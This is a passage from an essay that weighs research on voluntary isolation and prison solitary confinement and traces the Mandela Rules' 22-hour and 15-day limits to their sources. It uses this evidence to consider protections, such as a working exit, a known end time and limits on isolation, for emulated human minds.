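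Experiments with noise come a little closer to separating the two effects. Around 1970, David Glass and Jerome Singer exposed volunteers to bursts of loud noise. They gave some of them a button that would stop it, but asked them not to press it unless they had to. Volunteers with the button persisted longer with insoluble puzzles afterwards than those without one, although hardly anyone had used it. Being able to end an unpleasant condition may therefore help people even if they never do so.

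Lack of control can't explain everything, though. Zubek's volunteers were free to go, and their alpha rhythm slowed anyway.

### Long isolation by choice

If choice were enough to protect people, long voluntary isolation would generally go well, and sometimes it does. Beatriz Flamini, a Spanish climber, came out of a cave near Granada in April 2023 after about 500 days, interrupted by eight days in a tent because of a technical fault. She had no clock and guessed that 160 or 170 days had passed. She said she hadn't wanted to leave.

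The French geologist Michel Siffre also chose his isolation. In 1972 he spent about six months in a Texas cave for an experiment he had designed, with a telephone line to the surface. He became severely depressed and thought about suicide. Véronique Le Guen spent 111 days in a French cave in 1988 and killed herself a little over a year later, though nobody can show that the isolation contributed. Both could have asked to come out, but that may have been hard because a team, a scientific result and their reputations depended on their staying.

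People who choose to go to Antarctica often can't leave when they want to. Richard Byrd spent several months of 1934 alone in a weather hut, where fumes gave him carbon monoxide poisoning. He hid his illness in his radio messages because he feared that a rescue party would die in the polar night. His low mood is poor evidence about solitude, since the poisoning could have caused it, but his case shows that consent given at the start means little when conditions change.

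Crews at polar stations have company, so studying them provides better evidence about confinement than about solitude. In a 2008 review, Lawrence Palinkas and Suedfeld estimated that about 5% of people who winter there develop a psychiatric disorder, while others report lasting benefits. In 1984 the doctor at Argentina's Brown Station reportedly burned it down after learning he had to stay for the winter. That is only an anecdote, but it suggests people may find having their stay extended harder to bear than a long stay they had planned for.

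People on silent retreats know when the retreat will end and can leave early, but some still come to harm. In 2017 Jared Lindahl and colleagues published interviews with 60 Western Buddhist meditators about difficult experiences, some of which led to hospital stays. The researchers sought out people with such difficulties, so we can't estimate from the interviews how common they are. The harm may also come more from intensive meditation than from silence.

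Choice probably helps, but it doesn't make isolation safe. The good outcomes also come from people who, unlike most, wanted to be alone for months.

### What choice would mean for an emulation

A rule for emulations should therefore probably require an exit and a known end time as well as a minimum amount of input. The evidence for the exit is stronger because it comes from the yoked experiments. The evidence for a known end time is mainly animal findings on predictability and the immersion study in which telling people the time helped them endure. But a clock that shows subjective time would take almost no resources, so weak evidence may be enough to justify requiring one. Neither an exit nor a known end time can replace a minimum amount of input, given what happened to Siffre and to Zubek's volunteers.

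To exit, an emulation would signal the operator, who has to decide what the signal does. Pausing the emulation ends the experience immediately, but the emulation hasn't escaped if it later resumes in the same silence. A real exit has to move it to a different environment, such as one with normal input and somebody to talk to.

Copying can also undermine an emulation's choice to stop. Suppose an emulation asks to stop after three subjective days, and the operator restarts it from a checkpoint saved before the isolation, repeating this until one run lasts the full ten days. The emulation could stop in every run, but the operator selected the run in which it didn't. A request to stop should therefore count against further runs from the same checkpoint under the same conditions.

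The Glass and Singer result also suggests that a fake button might reduce distress as much as a real one, at least until the emulation presses it. So a rule has to require that the exit works, not just that the emulation believes it does. A passive or confused emulation may not use the exit, so someone should also ask it now and then whether it wants to go on, as Loose and colleagues did over the intercom after an hour. An emulated mouse can't answer that question, but if it has a body that can press a lever, it could learn beforehand that doing so brings back light and sound.

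Consent is harder to establish for an emulation. Suppose a woman agrees, before her brain is scanned, that her emulation may spend ten subjective days without input. The emulation will remember signing the form and will probably still have the values that led to the decision, so her consent should carry some weight. But only the emulation goes through the ten days. If it and the woman are different people by then, she has consented to something that happens to somebody else. Even if they count as the same person, people who consent to an experiment can normally withdraw, as everyone in Feinstein's pool could.

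The original person's signed consent can at most permit the isolation to begin, and the emulation must be able to withdraw that consent. If the operator has given the emulation no way to refuse, the isolation is involuntary even if the original person agreed to it.

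## Weighing the evidence on solitary confinement

Prisoners in solitary confinement can't leave when they want, and many don't know when it will end. Their isolation can last from days to decades, according to *We just needed to open the door*, a case study of reform in North Dakota. Researchers can therefore study long, involuntary isolation in prisons, which they could not do in laboratories. But prison staff don't choose people for isolation at random, and isolation cells differ from ordinary cells in much more than the lack of company. Researchers who have read the same studies still disagree about how much harm the isolation itself does.

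### What isolated prisoners told interviewers

The psychiatrist Stuart Grassian interviewed 14 men in isolation at Walpole prison in Massachusetts and described a specific syndrome in *Psychopathological Effects of Solitary Confinement* (1983). More than half could no longer tolerate ordinary stimuli such as plumbing noise. Well over half had panic attacks, and almost a third heard voices, often whispering. Grassian reported that the symptoms faded quickly once the isolation stopped.

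The men were suing over their conditions, which gave them a reason to report harm. Grassian thought they were playing their symptoms down, so he encouraged them to say more. He may have been right, but his encouragement is the kind of cue that Orne and Scheibe warned about. We also can't estimate how common the syndrome is from 14 litigants.

The psychologist Craig Haney drew a better sample at Pelican Bay, a California "supermax" prison built for long-term isolation. In the early 1990s he interviewed 100 randomly chosen prisoners from its isolation unit, and he published the results in 2003. Of these prisoners, 91% reported anxiety, 88% ruminated or had intrusive thoughts, 77% were chronically depressed, 41% had hallucinations and 27% had thoughts of suicide. These rates are far higher than in the general public. But Haney had no comparison group of ordinary prisoners, who are also much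 more distressed than the public. He also conducted the interviews in connection with a lawsuit.

A later study in Washington State found lower rates. Keramet Reiter and colleagues (2020) interviewed 106 randomly chosen prisoners in long-term isolation and rated their symptoms on a standard psychiatric scale. About half had clinically significant depression, anxiety or guilt. The two studies' methods differ too much to tell whether Washington's prisoners were better off than Pelican Bay's.

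The interviews are good evidence that many isolated prisoners suffer, and they describe the suffering better than any questionnaire. They don't show how many of these prisoners would have suffered in an ordinary cell.

### Self-harm and deaths in official records

Medical records don't depend on what prisoners are willing to tell an interviewer, and they cover far more people than interview studies do. In *Solitary Confinement and Risk of Self-Harm Among Jail Inmates*, Fatos Kaba and colleagues (2014) used the medical records of nearly 245,000 stays in New York City's jails. Solitary confinement was part of 7.3% of the stays, but those stays accounted for 53.3% of the 2,182 acts of self-harm. After adjustment for serious mental illness, age, ethnicity, sex and length of stay, people who had been in solitary were 6.9 times as likely to harm themselves as those who had not.

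The timing of the self-harm complicates this. Compared with people who never went to solitary, those who did harmed themselves about twice as often per day while they were in it, but more than six times as often on their other days in jail. If isolation led to self-harm only by making people miserable while it lasted, we would expect the rate to be higher in solitary than outside it. Kaba and colleagues suggest that some inmates hurt themselves to avoid solitary or get out of it, since an injury could get them moved to a clinic. That would be evidence that people dread solitary, but not a measure of the psychological damage it does. The people who ended up in solitary may also have been more likely to harm themselves anyway.

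Data on deaths are harder to misread. Brinkley-Rubinstein and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Restrictive Housing During Incarceration With Mortality After Release*, followed people who left North Carolina's prisons between 2000 and 2015. According to a summary by the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health (2019), people who had spent time in restrictive housing, the prison system's term for solitary confinement, were 24% more likely to die in the first year after release than those who had not. They were also 78% more likely to die by suicide, 54% more likely to die by homicide, and 127% more likely to die of an opioid overdose in the first two weeks.

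A Danish study found a similar result, although its prisoners spent much less time in isolation. Medical Xpress' *Solitary confinement significantly increases post-prison death risk* (2020) describes the study, in which Christopher Wildeman of Cornell University tracked nearly 14,000 people. Of those who had been in solitary, most for less than a week, 4.5% died within five years of release. That rate was 60% higher than among the others, so about 2.8% of the others must have died.

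There is less research on deaths in custody. The figures in *The use of solitary confinement and in-custody mortality in North Carolina* (LeMasters, Levintow and colleagues, 2025) match the finding reported in July 2026 that solitary confinement more than doubles the risk of dying in prison, so the paper is probably the source. The study followed 41,525 people who entered North Carolina's prisons between 2021 and 2023, nearly a quarter of whom spent time in solitary. The death rate was 4.23 per 100,000 person-weeks among those who had been in solitary and 1.96 among those who had not, or roughly one death a year per 450 people compared with one per 980.

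Only 43 people died, so the estimate is imprecise. The published rates and confidence intervals are consistent with 14 deaths among people who had been in solitary and 29 among the rest. With those counts, the true ratio of the death rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1 to 4.1. The rates are also unadjusted, so other differences between the two groups could have contributed to the gap.

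Advocates sometimes report such findings more strongly than the data allow. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *NC Prison Overview* (2025) says that 14 people died "while in solitary confinement" over the same three years. But LeMasters and colleagues compared people who had ever been in solitary with people who never had, so some of the 14 may well have died after returning to an ordinary cell. If solitary causes deaths, the remedy might depend on whether they happen in the cell or months later.

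The Marshall Project (2026) and its partners found at least 47 suicides in restrictive housing in Mississippi prisons over the past decade, a majority of the suicides they examined. Most prisoners are not in restrictive housing at any one time, so this share is disproportionately high. It could mean that isolation drives people to suicide, that prisons isolate people who are already suicidal, or both.

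### Who ends up in isolation

Prisons don't choose people for solitary at random, which is a problem for all these comparisons. *We just needed to open the door* notes that people with serious mental illness or cognitive impairment are overrepresented in solitary. Sometimes the illness is the official reason for isolating them. The University of Rhode Island's *Refining the solitary confinement reform debate* (2025) lists severe mental illness among the grounds for protective custody, along with leaving a gang and being at risk from other prisoners.

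To see how much this can matter, suppose isolation has no effect on self-harm. Each year, 10% of prisoners with a certain illness harm themselves, compared with 1% of other prisoners. If prisoners with the illness make up half of those in isolation but only a tenth of those outside it, then 5.5% of isolated prisoners will harm themselves each year, compared with 1.9% of those who aren't isolated. Isolation would seem to almost triple the risk.

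Self-harm can also lead to isolation. *Public Health and Prisons*, a review, notes that some states punish self-harm as an offence or a breach of the rules. Where the punishment is solitary confinement, a study that compares "ever isolated" with "never isolated" prisoners will include injuries that happened before the isolation in the isolated group's total.

Many states also hold disproportionate numbers of Black, Indigenous and other non-white prisoners in solitary (Cloud, 2023). If those groups differ in their risk of dying after release, for instance because of where they live and what health care they can get, comparing deaths among prisoners who were and were not isolated mixes that difference with the effect of isolation.

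Researchers can adjust for what they have measured, as Kaba and colleagues did for serious mental illness. But a diagnosis in a file is a crude measure, and hardly anyone records impulsiveness, debts to other prisoners or a plan to go back to heroin. To explain away a risk ratio *R*, an unmeasured difference between prisoners must be associated with both isolation and the outcome by a factor of at least *R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1)). For the 24% increase in North Carolina, that factor is about 1.8. An unrecorded trait that made prisoners 1.8 times as likely to be isolated and 1.8 times as likely to die could therefore account for the whole result, which seems quite possible. Kaba's ratio of 6.9 would need a factor of about 13, which is much less plausible, but the formula doesn't cover self-harm that leads to solitary or is meant to avoid it.

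So I would not treat the association between solitary confinement and death after release as evidence of the "detrimental impact" of solitary on mortality, as the Vera Institute of Justice's *Study Links Solitary Confinement to Increased Risk of Death After Release* (2019) does.

Denmark offers a fairer comparison, because its courts used to isolate many people awaiting trial for reasons that had little to do with their mental health or conduct in jail. The aim was to stop them from coordinating their stories with accomplices. Henrik Steen Andersen and colleagues (2000), in *A longitudinal study of prisoners on remand*, followed 133 of these prisoners and 95 others awaiting trial who were not isolated. A psychiatric disorder developed in 28% of the isolated group and 15% of the others. Most cases were adjustment disorders (anxiety or low mood in reaction to a stressful change), and psychosis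 was rare. The groups may still have differed, since the police are more likely to worry about accomplices in serious cases. But the study is some of the best evidence that isolation causes harm, and it suggests that the harm is usually milder than Grassian's syndrome.

Random assignment would solve the selection problem, and researchers have tried it for short periods. In 1972 Paul Gendreau and colleagues randomly assigned ten of twenty volunteers in a Canadian prison to a week of solitary. The isolated men's alpha rhythm slowed, much as it did in Zubek's volunteers. With emulations, an operator could remove selection by starting two copies from the same checkpoint and isolating one, but this would risk causing the harm the experiment is meant to test for.

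### The Colorado study and the dispute about it

*One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation* (O'Keefe et al., 2010) followed 247 men in Colorado's prison system for a year. It surprised people on both sides of the debate more than any other study. Administrative segregation is isolation for security or management reasons, and in Colorado it meant about 23 hours a day alone in a cell.

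The researchers compared five groups. Two were in segregation, one of men with mental illness and one of men without. Two more, divided the same way, were in the general prison population. The men in these two groups had also got into enough trouble to risk segregation, so they should have resembled the segregated men more than ordinary prisoners would. The fifth group lived in a prison for people with severe psychiatric problems.

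About every three months, the men filled in standard questionnaires on anxiety, depression, anger, psychotic symptoms, oversensitivity to stimuli, withdrawal and other problems, and took a cognitive test. O'Keefe and colleagues expected the segregated men to get worse, and those with mental illness to get worse fastest.

Neither happened. All five groups improved on average, mostly between the first and second tests, and then stayed about the same. Roughly 20% of the men improved over the year and 7% got worse, while most showed no clear change. The segregated men reported more distress than a healthy population would, but they had done so from the start.

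Critics, among them Grassian, Haney and the psychiatrist Terry Kupers, made three main objections. First, they said the comparison was contaminated, since many segregated men had spent weeks in a punishment cell before their first test, and some of the comparison group spent time in isolation during the year. Second, they distrusted self-report, because prisoners may hide symptoms from somebody who works for the prison system. Grassian and Kupers pointed to the study's own records of psychiatric emergencies, which they thought showed more trouble in segregation than the questionnaires did. Third, they argued that the comparison groups were poor, since men who had just faced a disciplinary hearing were in crisis themselves.

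O'Keefe and her colleagues accepted that the groups were not pure, which is hard to avoid when a prison decides where people live. They replied that the men had reported many symptoms, so the men evidently weren't hiding everything, and that the team had predicted the opposite result. They also warned against applying the findings to prisons with worse conditions, and denied that the study endorsed segregation. Jamie Fellner of Human Rights Watch, a critic of segregation, co-authored the 2013 journal version.

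Isolation in the comparison group shrinks the difference between the groups, so the study can't show that segregation is as harmless as ordinary prison. It doesn't affect the finding that most segregated men did not get steadily worse. The late first test is a more serious problem for that finding. If most of the damage happens in the first few weeks, it happened before the researchers started measuring, which would explain the high initial scores. But the general population groups also improved between the first two tests, which suggests that everyone was first tested at a bad time.

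An earlier Canadian study has a similar result and a similar weakness. Ivan Zinger and colleagues (2001) found no deterioration over 60 days of administrative segregation, but only 60 of the 136 prisoners who began the study finished it. If the people who coped worst left segregation first, the rest would look resilient.

### Why the meta-analyses sound so different

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, usually by expressing each result as a difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations. In *Quantitative Syntheses of the Effects of Administrative Segregation on Inmates' Well-Being* (2016), Robert Morgan and colleagues published two meta-analyses that separate teams had carried out independently. Both found small to moderate harm, which by convention means roughly 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average isolated prisoner would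 be worse off than about 58% to 69% of the comparison group. Morgan and colleagues compared this to the effect of imprisonment in general and concluded that the data did not support claims of lasting emotional damage.

Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020) reached a more worrying conclusion in *Shedding Light on “the Hole”*. They found that solitary confinement is associated with more psychological symptoms, self-harm and deaths, especially by suicide. They included only studies that had a comparison group, met a working definition of solitary confinement and measured outcomes after prisoners had experienced it.

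The two reviews disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A modest difference in average symptoms is compatible with a large difference in rare events such as suicide, because a few people can be badly affected while the average hardly changes. Luigi and colleagues included deaths, whereas Morgan and colleagues mainly looked at how the typical prisoner was doing.

They also relied on different kinds of evidence. Studies that follow the same people over time, like Colorado's, control for fixed differences between prisoners but miss harm that occurred before the first test. Comparisons after exposure include that harm, but they also include illness that people had before they entered solitary. The interviews with the highest symptom rates had no comparison group, so they couldn't contribute to either kind of estimate. Haney has objected that Morgan's pooled results depend heavily on a few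 flawed studies, especially Colorado's. The objection is fair because pooling studies reduces random error but not a bias they share. It applies equally to the results from Luigi and colleagues, who pooled studies that share the problem of selection.

### Isolation, bad cells and uncertainty

Even a perfect comparison between isolated and other prisoners would measure the combined effect of several conditions. Brinkley-Rubinstein and colleagues list social isolation, sensory deprivation, physical idleness, fewer visits and less access to programmes. Guards in many units also handcuff prisoners whenever they leave the cell. The Marshall Project reports that the US Department of Justice called conditions in Mississippi's isolation units "breeding grounds for suicide, self-inflicted injury, fires, and assaults". Fires and assaults are not effects of solitude on the mind, and an emulation would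 not face them unless somebody simulated them.

Health care also gets worse in solitary. *The body in isolation*, a study of physical health in Washington's isolation units, links solitary to problems such as skin irritation, weight changes and muscle or joint pain. Poor air, bad food, lack of exercise and delayed treatment could cause most of these without any loneliness. Pain and untreated illness presumably also make people more depressed.

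A 2021 meta-analysis of suicide in prison by Shaoling Zhong and colleagues comes closer to isolating the lack of company. Prisoners in single cells had nearly seven times the odds of suicide, and those without visits had nearly twice the odds. Many single cells are in ordinary wings, where prisoners work and eat with others, so the harsh regime of an isolation unit can't explain all of this. Selection might, because staff often give single cells to prisoners who would endanger a cellmate. A cellmate can also interrupt a suicide or call for help, which would save lives even if his company didn't improve the other prisoner's mood. Company can also be harmful, since *Public Health and Prisons* links self-harm to overcrowding and victimisation as well as to isolation.

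The effect of not knowing when isolation will end is even harder to separate. Prisoners isolated as punishment often have a fixed term, whereas those in administrative segregation may stay until a committee decides otherwise. Any difference between the two groups could have other causes, because they are isolated for different reasons and usually for different lengths of time. The animal experiments on control are better evidence than the prison studies that an open-ended term is worse than a fixed one.

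Light and noise vary so much between isolation units that prison studies provide little evidence about a sensory minimum. They give more support to a contact minimum, because nearly all the conditions researchers have studied involve a lack of company, though always in combination with other factors.

### Duration, recovery and who is most at risk

The evidence is mixed on whether longer isolation does more harm, though the idea seems reasonable. UNC reports that in North Carolina, both the number of placements and stays of more than 14 consecutive days were linked to outcomes after release. A Danish study by Dorte Sestoft and colleagues (1998) found that prisoners who stayed in solitary for more than four weeks were about 20 times as likely to enter hospital for psychiatric reasons as those who were not isolated. But Wildeman found higher mortality among people who had mostly been in solitary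 for only a few days, and the Colorado men did not get steadily worse over a year.

None of these studies shows a threshold duration below which isolation is safe and above which it becomes dangerous. To find one, researchers would have to compare many durations and show that the risk suddenly starts to climb. Comparing stays above and below 14 days can't show this, because the longer stays would look worse even if the risk rose by the same small amount every day. The same would be true of a cutoff at 10 or 20 days. Wildeman himself said that the harmful amount of exposure is unknown. The 15-day limit in the Nelson Mandela Rules must therefore rest partly on something other than a measured threshold.

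The people who stay longest in solitary confinement are also unusual. Some are there because they are violent or belong to a gang, which makes long isolation look more harmful than it is. Others have coped well enough that nobody moved them to a hospital, which makes it look safer than it is.

Many of the immediate symptoms seem to go away once the isolation ends. The prisoners Grassian studied improved quickly, and the Danish prisoners in Andersen's study had better mental health after moving from solitary to ordinary custody. Other effects may last. Brian Hagan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 119 people who had recently left prison and found symptoms of post-traumatic stress in 43% of those who had been in solitary, compared with 16% of the rest. The study had no measurements from before the isolation, and traumatic experiences are common among all prisoners, so it is unclear how much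 of the difference solitary caused.

Responses to solitary confinement also vary widely between people. In New York, self-harm was more common among people with serious mental illness and those aged 18 or under. The mentally ill men in Colorado were more distressed than the others throughout the year, although segregation did not clearly make them deteriorate faster. Nobody can yet predict who will be among the roughly 7% who get worse, and average results are little help in protecting them.

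## Tracing the 22-hour and 15-day limits to their sources

The Nelson Mandela Rules set limits of 22 hours a day and 15 days in a row, although no study of prisoners has found such a threshold. Because these limits are so well known, anyone writing a contact minimum for emulations will be tempted to copy them, but whether that makes sense depends on where they came from.

### Twenty-two hours

The 22-hour figure comes from a description of prison practice. In 2007 a group of experts adopted the Istanbul Statement on the Use and Effects of Solitary Confinement, which defined solitary confinement as physically isolating people in their cells for 22 to 24 hours a day. Juan Méndez, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on torture (an independent expert), adopted the same definition in 2011. Méndez (2011), in *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment*, notes that many prisons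 let isolated prisoners out for one hour of exercise a day, alone. The UN's 1955 prison rules had required at least an hour a day in the open air, weather permitting, for prisoners who didn't work outdoors.

A prison that allowed only this hour out kept people in their cells for 23 hours a day. Kapoor and Trestman, in *Mental Health Effects of Restrictive Housing*, give 23 hours as the typical definition of solitary confinement. A 22-hour threshold covers that regime and leaves a one-hour margin, so a prison can't escape the definition by adding a shower and a short walk. This is a sensible way to draft a rule, but it doesn't show whether 20 hours alone is much better for a person than 22.

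In 2015, Rule 44 kept the Istanbul Statement's 22-hour threshold but applied it to hours of confinement "without meaningful human contact" instead of hours in a cell. A prisoner who spends three hours a day alone in a walled yard is not in solitary confinement under the older wording, but arguably is under Rule 44, because he is still confined and still has no company. The newer wording is easier to apply to an emulation, which has no cell.

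### Fifteen days

The 15-day figure first appears as a proposed worldwide limit in paragraph 26 of Méndez's 2011 report. He acknowledges the "arbitrary nature" of deciding when an already harmful regime becomes unacceptable. He chose 15 days because, according to the literature he surveyed, some of the harmful psychological effects can become irreversible at that point. Later in the report, he calls for an absolute ban on solitary confinement beyond 15 days.

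The footnote to paragraph 26 cites one paper, Haney's *Mental Health Issues in Long-Term Solitary and "Supermax" Confinement* (2003), which includes the Pelican Bay interviews. Haney writes that every published study of involuntary isolation lasting longer than ten days, in which people could not end it at will, had found negative psychological effects. His threshold is ten days, not fifteen, and he does not claim that the effects are irreversible after that point. Even for 2003, his claim seems too strong, since the Canadian study by Zinger and colleagues had already found no deterioration, though many participants dropped out.

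Even if the claim were true, it wouldn't make the tenth day a turning point. Shalev's *The health effects of solitary confinement* describes two studies, one lasting four days and the other ten, that found little or no harm in prisoners who had volunteered for isolation. Haney's wording excludes both studies because they were voluntary and because they were short. The remaining studies were both longer and involuntary, so we can't tell whether the extra days or the lack of choice explains the different results.

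Haney separately describes "social pathologies", habits that help a prisoner cope with a supermax prison but disable him elsewhere. Some prisoners come to depend on the institution to organise their lives, some stop starting any activity, and some begin to fear the company they used to crave. He thinks these changes can become more or less permanent. But he is writing about long-term prisoners, many of whom spend years in isolation, and he doesn't give a number of days after which the changes occur. He also writes that taking people out of these prisons often does much to reduce or remove the harm, and that nobody knows how many won't recover.

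The paper supports the claim that long isolation can do lasting damage to some people, but not the claim that this damage starts at day 15.

Other evidence doesn't point to a 15-day limit either. Méndez quotes a finding that a decline in brain activity is reversible for up to seven days but may not be after "a long period". He credits Grassian in a footnote, but Shalev traces the words to a 1969 paper by Scott and Gendreau, who measured isolated prisoners' brain activity daily. They observed seven days, and the claim about longer periods is conjecture. The Danish study of psychiatric admissions points to four weeks.

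Grassian's interviews with prisoners at Walpole complicate the 15-day claim. The men had been isolated for 11 days to 10 months, and Massachusetts law required the prison to give them a break of at least 24 hours every 15 days. According to Shalev, the quick improvement that Grassian reported came during these breaks. She also cites reports of anxiety, nightmares and poor memory long after release, so some effects may well last. But she knew of no study that had followed formerly isolated prisoners after they left prison, and such a study is needed to support a claim of irreversible harm. Campagna, Kowalski and colleagues remark that the "dosage" of confinement has received less attention than whether it does harm.

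The Massachusetts rule had already used 15 days as an interval in prison law, but nothing connects it to Méndez's choice. Méndez is Argentine, and "quince días" (fifteen days) is an ordinary way of saying a fortnight in Spanish, so the limit may simply mean two weeks, though this is only a guess.

### From "arbitrary" to "not arbitrary"

Méndez defended the 15-day limit much more confidently in his *Preface to a Sourcebook on Solitary Confinement* (2014), writing that it "is not arbitrary" and that most of the scientific literature shows certain changes in brain function after 15 days, as well as harm that can become irreversible. The preface cites no study for this. His 2011 report put changes in brain activity earlier, at a few days in one paragraph and at seven days in another. Zubek's volunteers also had a slower alpha rhythm after a week.

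Perhaps he only meant that the changes are present by day 15, which is probably true. But they are also present on day 8, so this can't be a reason to choose 15.

The same preface qualifies the limit in a way that people who quote it tend to leave out. Méndez explains that 15 days is the maximum for extreme conditions, meaning 24 hours a day in a cell with no natural light, furniture, radio, or reading and writing material. If prisoners get an hour or two of exercise outside the cell and have mail, radio or television, he thinks a longer limit may be acceptable, decided case by case. He also warns that isolation shorter than 15 days can amount to ill-treatment or even torture. Yet he ends by insisting that solitary confinement must never exceed 15 days.

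Rule 44 has no such sliding scale. Its 15-day limit applies to everyone who spends 22 hours a day without meaningful contact, including prisoners with two hours of exercise and a television. The rule is therefore stricter than this part of Méndez's argument justifies, though it may still be the better rule for other reasons.

### How governments agreed on the numbers

The revision of the 1955 rules began with a General Assembly resolution in December 2010. *The process of Review of the UN Standard Minimum Rules* (2015), a briefing by a group of campaigning organisations, records four meetings of government experts, in Vienna, Buenos Aires, Vienna again and Cape Town. The experts decided to revise only the most outdated areas, including discipline and solitary confinement, and agreed that no change should lower an existing standard. Méndez urged them in 2013 to define prolonged solitary confinement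 and ban it. Several rules were unresolved after the third meeting, but delegates from 41 states reached consensus on all of them in Cape Town in March 2015. The General Assembly adopted the revised rules that December.

van Zyl Smit (2023), in *Dignity unlocked*, explains how the limit on solitary confinement got through. The American delegation in Cape Town included experienced prison managers who could speak with authority about the advantages of using less of it as punishment. Campaigners had prepared detailed proposals and took a pragmatic approach, and he considers this cooperation crucial. In other words, the 15 days won because people who ran prisons thought they could live with them and people who wanted reform thought they were worth having. That is a respectable origin for a rule, but it isn't a medical one.

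The rules are not a treaty, which was a condition of reaching consensus. The experts had rejected a binding instrument at their first meeting. Some lawyers think that particular rules have become binding through custom, but van Zyl Smit finds only limited evidence that the rules have changed conditions in prisons. *New UN "Mandela Rules" on standards for prisoners*, by the American architects' group ADPSR, criticized draft standards from the American Correctional Association for allowing stays far longer than 15 days. Ross (2026), in *How U.S. Federal Prisons Fail International Human Rights Standards*, argues that American federal prisons still violate the rules.

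### What Rules 43 to 45 require

The two numbers are only part of the scheme. As reprinted in *UN Standard Minimum Rules on the Treatment of Prisons (2015 Rev)*, the three rules work together:

- Rule 43 prohibits indefinite and prolonged solitary confinement, along with corporal punishment, collective punishment and cuts to food or water. It also prohibits putting a prisoner in a dark or constantly lit cell. Prisons may restrict family contact for a limited time but may not forbid it as a punishment.
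- Rule 44 contains the definitions that use the two numbers.
- Rule 45 allows solitary confinement below the limit only in exceptional cases, as a last resort, for as short a time as possible, with independent review and authorisation. A court or prison may not impose it just because of the prisoner's sentence.

Rule 45 also protects certain groups. Prisons should not isolate people with mental or physical disabilities when isolation would make their condition worse. For women and children, the rule keeps the prohibitions in earlier UN standards. Among women, the Bangkok Rules of 2010 protect only those who are pregnant, breastfeeding or in prison with infants from isolation as a punishment. A 1990 resolution bars it as a punishment for juveniles. Méndez had wanted a ban on isolating children for any reason or any length of time.

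The ban on dark and constantly lit cells is the closest these rules come to a sensory minimum, but it sets no number. It excludes only the two extremes, perhaps because nobody could say how much light is enough.

The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee recommended in 2011 that solitary confinement as a punishment last no more than 14 days for a given offence, and preferably less. The European Prison Rules, which the Council of Europe amended in 2020 partly to reflect the Mandela Rules, adopted the 22-hour threshold but not the 15-day limit. They require each country to set a maximum in its own law, which suggests that the 15-day limit is not a medical finding.

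### A fixed limit on a gradual harm

A "bright line" is a limit that applies without anyone having to judge the individual case. Suppose, for illustration, that every day of isolation adds 0.1 percentage points to a person's risk of lasting harm. A 15-day limit then permits a risk of 1.5% and a ten-day limit permits 1%, with no sudden change in risk on either day. Choosing between them requires a judgment, informed but not determined by the data, about how much risk is acceptable for the sake of whatever the extra five days achieve.

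A fixed limit can still be useful. Without one, isolation would have to stop when it starts to do serious damage, which requires somebody to notice. Haney argues that some prisoners deteriorate without realising it, and Shalev reports that isolated prisoners often play down their problems. Staff who see a quiet man through a hatch may conclude that he is coping. An inspector can check a fixed limit from two dates in a register, without having to judge the prisoner's state of mind. A fixed limit also settles in advance when isolation must end, which is useful because a prison governor can nearly always find a reason for one more day. The same would be true of an operator of emulated minds whose experiment is almost finished.

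The usual objection to a fixed limit is that people and conditions differ, so any single number will be too long for some and needlessly short for others. Méndez's sliding scale would account for these differences better, but it would also let a prison isolate people for weeks longer if it made a small improvement such as installing a radio, and someone would have to decide how much extra time each improvement allows. The Mandela Rules keep the limit fixed but allow isolation to end sooner, through the duty to keep it short, the protections for certain groups and daily visits from health staff. I think this is better, provided the people who apply the rules remember that the limit is a convention.

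If people take the 15-day limit for a measured threshold, day 14 looks safe, and the duty to keep isolation as short as possible seems like a formality. If 15 days is supposed to be the point at which brains suffer permanent damage, a study like Colorado's, in which most men did not get steadily worse over a year, also appears to refute the limit. The study doesn't undermine a limit openly presented as a short, round, checkable period, chosen because the risk is serious and nobody knows exactly how it grows. The mistake would be worse for emulations, because someone might adjust the 15 days for an emulation's fidelity or brain chemistry as though the number were a fact about neurons.

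People can also work around a fixed limit. Rule 44 counts consecutive days, so a prison that alternated 15 days of isolation with one day of company could isolate someone for about 342 days a year without the isolation counting as "prolonged". Rule 45 should prevent this, but applying it takes the kind of judgement that a fixed limit is meant to replace. Méndez cites a finding that Guantánamo had a 30-day maximum, but that staff returned some detainees to isolation after very short breaks for up to 18 months. The European Prison Rules partly address this by requiring that a prisoner who has served the maximum be allowed to recover before a new period begins. An emulation's operator could schedule a token conversation every fifteenth day far more easily than a prison could, so a limit for emulations would also need a recovery period or a cap on total time in isolation.

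## Learning from court rulings on prolonged isolation

Anyone who enforces a minimum for emulations will have to decide whether a period of isolation was bad enough to be unlawful even though the operator had a good reason for it. Judges have made this decision about prisoners for decades. Their rulings show which considerations influence decisions when the evidence is disputed, but they add no data on harm, since judges rely on existing studies and experts.

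### Cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment

Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits torture and "inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment" without exception, even in fighting terrorism. According to the European Court of Human Rights' ruling in *Ramirez Sanchez v. France* (2006), treatment must reach a minimum level of severity to violate Article 3. That level depends on how long the treatment lasted, its physical and mental effects and, in some cases, the person's sex, age and health. The Court has called treatment inhuman when it was premeditated, went on for hours and caused injury or intense suffering. Treatment is degrading if it arouses fear, anguish and a sense of inferiority that can humiliate people. The suffering must also exceed what lawful imprisonment inevitably involves.

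Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms prohibits "cruel and unusual treatment or punishment". Canadian courts take this to mean treatment that outrages standards of decency or is grossly disproportionate to what would have been appropriate. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution covers only "cruel and unusual punishments". An American prisoner has to prove both that the conditions deprived him of a basic human need or put him at substantial risk of serious harm, and that officials knew of the risk and disregarded it.

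All three tests resemble a binding minimum, because even a good reason is not supposed to justify treatment that fails them. But none specifies a number of hours or days, so a lot depends on how judges apply them.

### Total and relative isolation in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights considers isolation inhuman, regardless of the reason for it, only when it combines complete sensory isolation with total social isolation, which the Court says together "can destroy the personality". Separation from other prisoners does not meet this standard by itself. The standard goes back to a 1978 decision about members of the Red Army Faction, a German militant group. That decision cited a report on British interrogators in Northern Ireland, who had hooded prisoners and exposed them to constant noise, but had also made them stand for hours and deprived them of sleep and food. The report was therefore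 poor evidence about the effects of isolation alone.

Almost every prisoner gets some light, noise and contact with guards, so in practice the Court calls isolation "relative" and looks at its conditions, strictness, length, purpose and effects.

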